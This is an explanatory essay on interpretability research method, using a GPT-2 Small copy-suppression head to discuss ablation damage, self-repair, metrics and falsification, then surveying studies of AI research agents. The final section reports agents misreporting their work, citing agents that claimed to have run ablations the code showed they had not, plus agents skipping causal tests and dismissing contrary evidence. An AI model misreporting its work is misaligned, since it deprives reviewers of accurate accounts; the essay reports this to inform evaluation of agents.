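The experiment's design rules out the worst way the causal test could mislead. The edited vectors entered only L10H7's query, so the head still wrote what it normally writes for each token. If the researchers measured only the head's direct effect on the output, as they did in their main ablation, no later neuron could respond abnormally to the edit. With LayerNorm's divisor frozen, the projection leaves exactly the part of each score that the unembedding direction normally supplies.

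The projection could still have damaged the head's behaviour in two ways. If the researchers recomputed the divisor, LayerNorm would have inflated the projected vectors. The projection may also have changed how much attention the head gives to words overall. Many heads put most of their attention on the marker at the start of a text when their function doesn't apply. Suppose that L10H7 gives this marker a score of 5 and "love" a score of 3. "Love" then gets 12% of the attention between them. If the projection cuts the marker's score to 0 but leaves "love" at 3, "love" gets 95%. The head would still attend to "love" more than to other words for the hypothesised reason, but it would suppress "love" far too strongly, so the effect recovered would fall.

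Several controls could show how much of the loss is damage:

- Repeat the projection with the divisor frozen and with it recomputed.
- Leave the start marker's score at its normal value, so that the projection affects only the choice between words.
- Replace the deleted part of the query with its average, or with the same part from another text. If the score rises well above 25%, the head needed something in those dimensions but not much that was specific to the text.
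- Apply the same projection to other heads, and to other directions that are equally prominent in L10H7's query. This would show what score to expect from a false hypothesis.

The most direct control is to measure the model without altering it. McDougall and colleagues used normal runs when they divided up the scores in the sentences about Mary and John, so damage to the model can't explain why the unembedding direction supplied less than half of each main name mover's contribution. Repeating the calculation on ordinary text would show whether the 25% figure exaggerates the failure.

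### When later heads hide the effect

An ablation can also understate a component's importance because other components change what they do in response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers put "Mary" 3 points ahead of "John", the two suppressing heads take away 1 point, and the rest of the model adds 1. The lead is 3. If we ablate the name movers, the suppressing heads have no strong prediction to suppress, so their −1 becomes 0. Backup heads start to copy "Mary" and add half a point. The lead falls to 1.5, a drop of only 1.5 points, although the name movers had contributed 3.

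This is *self-repair*. To measure it in GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how much each later head contributed to the lead before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the self-repair is

(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation, not 39% of the name movers' original effect. In the invented example, the suppressing heads supply 1 of the 1.5 points of compensation (67%) but restore only a third of what the name movers contributed.

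Despite its name, self-repair through copy suppression doesn't require a mechanism that exists to deal with damage. The suppressing heads act against whatever the model is predicting, so they do less when the prediction disappears. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without *dropout*. This suggests that copy suppression doesn't depend on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

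Self-repair also affects tests of L10H7 itself. When this head doesn't suppress a token's prediction, L11H10, the other suppressing head, can suppress it in the next layer. The researchers ablated L10H7's paths through later components, then repeated the experiment with the path to L11H10 left intact. The loss rose roughly half as much the second time, so up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through L11H10.

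Measuring only a component's direct effect, or freezing the later components, avoids the problem. So self-repair can't explain the 25% if that figure measures only the direct effect.

### One ablation, three scores

For copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), the share of L10H7's effect that survives depends on the metric:

| Metric | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
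| Absolute change in loss | 45% |

Rises and falls in the loss on different texts cancel in the net figure, so it can understate the effect of a head that makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them.

The gap between 76.9% and 45% may partly come from how the two scores are calculated. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the change in loss grows in proportion to it. If CSPA left half of the change from ablation in place on every text, the KL divergence would be a quarter as large, giving a score of 75%, and the absolute change in loss would be half as large, giving a score of 50%. The real figures are close to these, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that the head has a separate function that KL divergence misses. Averaging absolute changes also gives more weight to cases where the head has little effect, and the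 description fits those cases worst.

If the same reasoning applies to the query projection, the 25% measured by KL divergence would be about 13% on a linear scale, and the 61% that the researchers reached with related tokens and learned corrections would be about 38%.

The square also helps explain why CSPA recovered more than half of the effect for many unrelated heads. An ablation needs to remove only 29% of the change in the logits to score 50%. Some of these heads may also copy tokens that the model already predicts, in which case they would attend to the same tokens as a suppressing head, and the restriction on earlier tokens would leave them largely intact. Measured from a baseline of 50%, L10H7's 76.9% is a little more than halfway to a perfect score.

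A poor choice of zero point can inflate a score further. When Redwood Research tested its explanation of the small transformer that checks brackets, the full set of claims had a loss of 1.22, which gave a "loss recovered" of 72%. On this scale, 0% was the transformer's loss on randomly shuffled labels, 4.30, and 100% was its normal loss, which was almost zero. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57 and score about 87%.

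The loss at the zero point was so high because the transformer is extremely confident. Shuffling the labels makes it confidently wrong on many strings, which produces a much higher loss than uncertain predictions would. The researchers defended the explanation by arguing that the scrubbed transformer's outputs still contained useful information and would probably beat the constant guess if they were made less confident. That is plausible, but a reader who saw only the 72% figure could not have known that the explanation needed defending.

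### Several explanations can pass

Even with a good metric and natural activations, more than one explanation can score well. Redwood Research first proposed that two of the bracket transformer's heads check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Together with a claim about a third head, this hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When the researchers added that the same two heads also check whether the first bracket is an opening one, the score rose to 93%. The 88% alone gave little sign that anything was missing, because a test based on swapping activations lowers a hypothesis's score only slightly if it names a property that nearly always accompanies the true one.

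Another experiment can sometimes separate such explanations. For example, L10H7's failures on capitalised words could mean that the query contains predictions of related names or a general signal that a name is likely. A text where a name is clearly coming but no particular name is likely would help distinguish the two, because only the general signal should then increase attention to earlier names.

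In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues used, the two sets of axes describe the same computation, so no experiment on the network alone can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as which description is simpler or matches the model's components.

Researchers usually test only the explanations they have thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that earlier work proposed a few candidate algorithms by hand, although the space of possible algorithms is vast. A perfect score can also be uninformative. Liu and Chen report that Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The more freedom researchers have to choose which activations count as a variable, the less a good match shows about the network.

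### What a failure and a pass each license

A keep-only test fails when the proposed input, in the form the experimenter left it, does not reproduce the head's normal behaviour. If controls rule out damage from the intervention, the failure shows that the input isn't enough on the texts tested. It doesn't show that the head ignores the input or that the description of what the head writes is wrong, and it doesn't identify the missing input. For L10H7, the projection and the division of scores in normal runs together justify rejecting the claim that the unembedding direction is nearly the whole query input.

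Passing a causal test shows that the proposed input can produce the measured share of the effect on the texts tested, when everything else is replaced as it was in that test. To conclude that the model normally works this way, researchers also need evidence that the edit acted through the model's usual pathway and that the most plausible rival explanation would have scored clearly worse.

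## When and how should researchers try to refute their own hypothesis?

After finishing their work on L10H7, the researchers published a list of lessons. The first was to brainstorm, as soon as possible, experiments that could refute an idea. The projection that overturned their belief about the head's query needed no training or new data, so they could probably have run it much earlier.

People often collect only evidence that supports their ideas. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried triples such as 8-10-12, and were told each time that the triple fitted. But the rule allowed any three rising numbers, which they could have discovered only by trying a triple that broke their guess, such as 1-2-10. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for the same bias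 in language models. Adding more of the unembedding direction to L10H7's query was the same kind of test as 8-10-12, because attention would also rise if the head read any of several other things.

### What the L10H7 researchers advised

The researchers also advised looking for flaws in the metric. They first relied on KL divergence, then noticed which effects it could miss and scored their ablation by loss as well. Choosing the metrics before seeing any scores helps, because someone with three scores can easily settle on the most favorable one.

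One of them kept a large colour-coded diagram of the project's main hypotheses and goals, finished experiments, and planned experiments. A separate box listed points of confusion, which the researcher tried, with mixed success, to turn into experiments before they piled up. A diagram like this makes it easy to spot a hypothesis that has a dozen finished experiments in its favour but no planned experiment that could refute it.

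They found it especially productive to study cases their ablation failed to capture. They ran a version of the ablation on ordinary text and looked for places where the head was clearly suppressing a copied token but the ablation missed the effect. They worked out why, adjusted the ablation and repeated the process, which is how they discovered that L10H7 also suppresses related words.

This cycle can improve a description but can't refute it, because the researchers picked out failures that already looked like copy suppression. If the head sometimes did something else, they would have passed over those cases. A random sample of the failures would include them.

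Cody Rushing, who wrote the paper's section on self-repair, described a different mistake. Rushing believed a hypothesis about self-repair and spent almost two weeks trying one complex ablation after another to demonstrate it. The results kept failing to confirm the hypothesis but never entirely refuted it.

Unclear results like these are still evidence. Suppose an experiment would clearly support the hypothesis 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An unclear result would then occur 30% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 80% of the time if it were false. After unclear results from three independent experiments, a researcher who started with even odds should put the odds that the hypothesis is false at about 19 to 1. Three variants of the same ablation provide weaker evidence, but they should still lower the researcher's confidence. Researchers can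 stop more easily if they decide in advance how many times to test an idea.

The researchers warned that their advice came from a single project. If they had followed it aggressively from the start, they might have run into different problems.

### How early is too early?

In 2025, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who supervised the project, divided research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses, and writing up the results. He thinks inexperienced researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring.

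How researchers should question their hypotheses depends on the stage of the research. While exploring, they mostly go wrong by getting attached to one or two ideas, so they should keep looking for others. Nanda recommends assigning most of one's probability to "something I haven't thought of yet".

Neel Nanda's work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello is a good example. Other researchers had tried to read from the model's activations whether each square held a black or a white piece. Linear probes, which look for a single direction, didn't work, so the researchers used more complex probes. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda explains that the model did represent the board with simple directions, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model had learned to play both colours,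 and more tests for black and white would not have suggested this representation.

At the testing stage, Nanda asks whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, not just whether his favourite hypothesis predicted it, though he considers it overkill to put explicit numbers on everything. Writing up requires the most scepticism, because the evidence has to convince someone else. Nanda recommends spending a lot of time at this stage looking for alternative explanations and for experiments that could distinguish between them. His impression is that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough, and he often dismisses a paper because it never tested a simple, boring explanation for its results.

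In the interview, Nanda describes three ways of working. Sometimes he has a guess and keeps trying to confirm it. Sometimes the experiments go so well that he worries about wishful thinking and tries to break his hypothesis. Sometimes he is confused, so he plots things and follows his curiosity. He says this undirected exploration has been the most productive. He still likes to have at least two hypotheses in mind, while assuming both are probably wrong, because someone with no expectations can't easily notice a surprise.

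Nanda also warns against too much scepticism, because researchers who refuse to explore the implications of a promising but unproven idea will struggle to design good experiments to test it. He thinks that believing something false for a while does little harm during exploration, provided the researcher moves quickly and keeps trying to falsify it.

Correlational tools are useful at this point. One view in HeadVis collects a head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head writes its largest outputs, then uses principal component analysis to plot each set along the few directions in which it varies most. Separate clusters suggest that the head has several behaviours. Luger and colleagues use the view to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score, and two behaviours may differ only in directions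 that the plot leaves out. A more direct test would split the head into several heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

Whether to run a refuting test now or later depends largely on its cost. Roughly,

days saved = P(hypothesis is false) × P(test exposes it) × days of later work that depend on it

Suppose a hypothesis has a 40% chance of being false and a test would expose it 80% of the time. If ten days of work depend on the hypothesis, the test saves 3.2 days on average, so it is well worth spending half a day on. If the hypothesis is a vague idea that the researcher might drop by tomorrow, only about a day of work depends on it, and the test saves about a third of a day. That doesn't justify three days of preparation, especially since a badly designed test could also lead the researcher to reject a good idea.

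Refuting a hypothesis undermines only the work that depends on it. For example, the results on what L10H7 writes survived because they didn't rely on the hypothesis about its query. Nanda advises researchers to ask how they could discover as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, and to run several quick, rough experiments before a slow, conclusive one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he also recommends working towards an objective task, since it is very easy to fool oneself without one.

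### A plan for L10H7

Here is a short plan that someone could have written for L10H7 before running any projection on its query.

- *Claim.* A token's own unembedding direction supplies at least 90% of the score that makes the head attend to that token.
- *Related words.* On this rival view, the query also reads predictions of variants, so a prediction of "prison" makes the head attend to "prisons".
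- *Companion signal.* On this rival view, the heads that copy a token also write something else, which supplies half of the score.
- *Test.* Keep only the token's own unembedding direction in the query, freeze the LayerNorm divisor, and measure the effect recovered on a few hundred passages. Then keep the directions of related words as well, without any learned corrections.
- *Time limit.* Two days, including a check for bugs.

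The plan also needs a predicted number for each hypothesis, and a rough calculation is enough. Suppose a text has 400 tokens, the head gives one of them 21% of its attention, and the others share the rest equally. (In the completions where L10H7 helped most, McDougall and colleagues found that the two most-attended tokens received 21% each on average.) For the softmax to give that token 21%, its score must be 4.7 higher than each of the other tokens' scores. If 90% of this gap survives the projection, the token gets 14% of the attention. If half of it survives, the token gets 2.5%.

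The head's effect on the logits shrinks in proportion to its attention, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of what is missing:

effect recovered ≈ 1 − (1 − new attention / old attention)²

This gives 90% when nine tenths of the gap survives and 23% when half of it does.

For the related-words hypothesis, we need to know how often the model predicts a variant of the attended token. A reasonable guess is 38%, since L10H7 suppressed a related word more strongly than the attended token in about that share of cases. The overlap between related directions would then preserve about half of the gap in those cases, and the average over all cases would be around 70%.

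| Hypothesis | Own direction only | Related words added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Related words | about 70% | at least 90% |
| Companion signal | about 23% | little higher |

The plan ends with the results that would make the researcher change their mind. If keeping the token's own direction recovers less than 80%, the researcher gives up the claim. If recovery is still below 50% after adding related words, the researcher also stops treating those words as the main explanation and starts looking for a companion signal.

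The measured 25% would have been enough to reject the claim immediately. It is very close to the companion signal's prediction, but the match is partly luck. The calculation treats all the other tokens alike and ignores the marker at the start of the text. More usefully, it shows that an input can supply half of a head's score and still recover less than a quarter of the head's effect. This would reconcile the 25% with the sentences about Mary and John, where the unembedding direction supplied almost half of each main name mover's contribution.

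The published 61% can't go in the second column because it also includes the learned corrections. The figure is hard to judge without a prediction to compare it with.

### Reporting a hypothesis that partly failed

McDougall and colleagues reported the failed projection in several parts of their paper. In the introduction, they write that they don't explain precisely when or how strongly copy suppression happens in different contexts. In the mechanism section, they say in one sentence, without giving a number, that a projection on the query recovered less than their main ablation. They discuss the problem again in "Complicating the Story" and list it in the conclusion as one of two limitations. The 25% and the 61% appear only in an appendix.

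The researchers disclosed the failure, but readers can easily underestimate it. The abstract includes the 76.9% that supports their account. Their outline of the main experiments says that L10H7 attends to the token the model is predicting "across 95.72% of the model's vocabulary". That sounds like a finding about real text, but it comes from the calculation on constructed inputs. Someone who reads only the main text would learn that the projection did worse than the ablation, but not that most of the effect had disappeared. The researchers were blunter in their list of lessons, where they called their poor understanding of the query the project's main limitation.

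It would be clearer to divide the hypothesis into parts and put each part's result next to the others:

- Tokens that the model strongly predicts account for nearly all of the head's effect (95.2%).
- Most of that effect comes from lowering the logit of the attended token (81.1%).
- The attended token's unembedding direction is not enough to produce the head's attention (25%).
- Nobody knows what the rest of the query represents.

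A reader can then accept the first two findings without assuming that the third part also succeeded. Luger and colleagues similarly introduce same-set suppression by saying that they only partly understand the head.

Nanda says he thinks well of a paper that discusses a key limitation and offers a partial rebuttal, and far less of one that ignores it. In his experience, people in mechanistic interpretability have responded well to negative results, although researchers may worry that admitting a failure will make their work look weak. He also recommends starting to write early, because gaps in the evidence often become obvious only during writing, and an early start may leave time to run the missing experiment.

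### Do AI agents test their hypotheses?

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, and several studies from 2026 measured whether they try to refute their ideas. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 31 small transformers whose components have known functions and let it choose its own methods. The agent ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 others, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from examples without loading the model.

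The researchers also built an agent that had to observe each component, propose a hypothesis and test it with an intervention. With the same language model as Claude Code, this agent described the overall task correctly just as often (76.7%) but described individual components better. One therefore couldn't tell from the task score alone that Claude Code had skipped the causal test in half of the cases. When the researchers removed the testing stage from their agent, the share of tasks it described correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4.

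An agent can also run a causal test that would never have refuted its hypothesis. In one case, the agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to change the MLP's activations and see whether performance dropped, which would happen if the MLP mattered for any reason. Human raters scored the agents' plans from 0 to 2 on how well they tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.24, though only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% of Claude's.

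Khan and colleagues then tested the agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent described seven of them incorrectly, often because it treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component caused the answer.

A good test also doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept. When looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the feature responded to those too, concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. But when the same model looked for a feature for Portuguese text, it chose one that had responded more strongly to the model's own English control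 (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). Similarly, GLM-5.2 saw a candidate feature for medical symptoms respond strongly to a patient history that contained no symptoms, but dismissed that response as negligible and chose the feature.

The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond selectively to the concept, close to the experts' 98.9. For choosing features that steer the model's output towards the concept, the best agent score was 31.5, compared with the experts' 57.8. The agents could measure only activations during their search, so they couldn't test a feature's causal effect before choosing it. The gap is therefore better evidence that selective features often have little causal effect than it is for Tan and colleagues' conclusion that agents lag in causal validation. The experts also had an advantage because some of their features came from public presets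 for steering.

Agents also neglect evidence outside interpretability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents in eight domains ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

Benchmarks that compare only an agent's final answer with published work give it no credit for testing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designed follow-up experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component. It matched published explanations about as well as a system that received one fixed set of results and couldn't run more experiments. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could reproduce from memory the published roles of the heads in the sentences about Mary and John, so a correct answer about those heads might not come from the experiments.

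Yet the follow-up experiments did challenge one published claim, that a certain head in Pythia-160M is a previous-token head. The agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Khan and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's failed and incomplete experiments visible so that people can review them. Reviewers need the code as well as the agent's summary, since *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when the code showed they hadn't. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces an agent that checks research by reading the write-up and running the code. Across 30 interpretability projects by people and AI agents, this agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.
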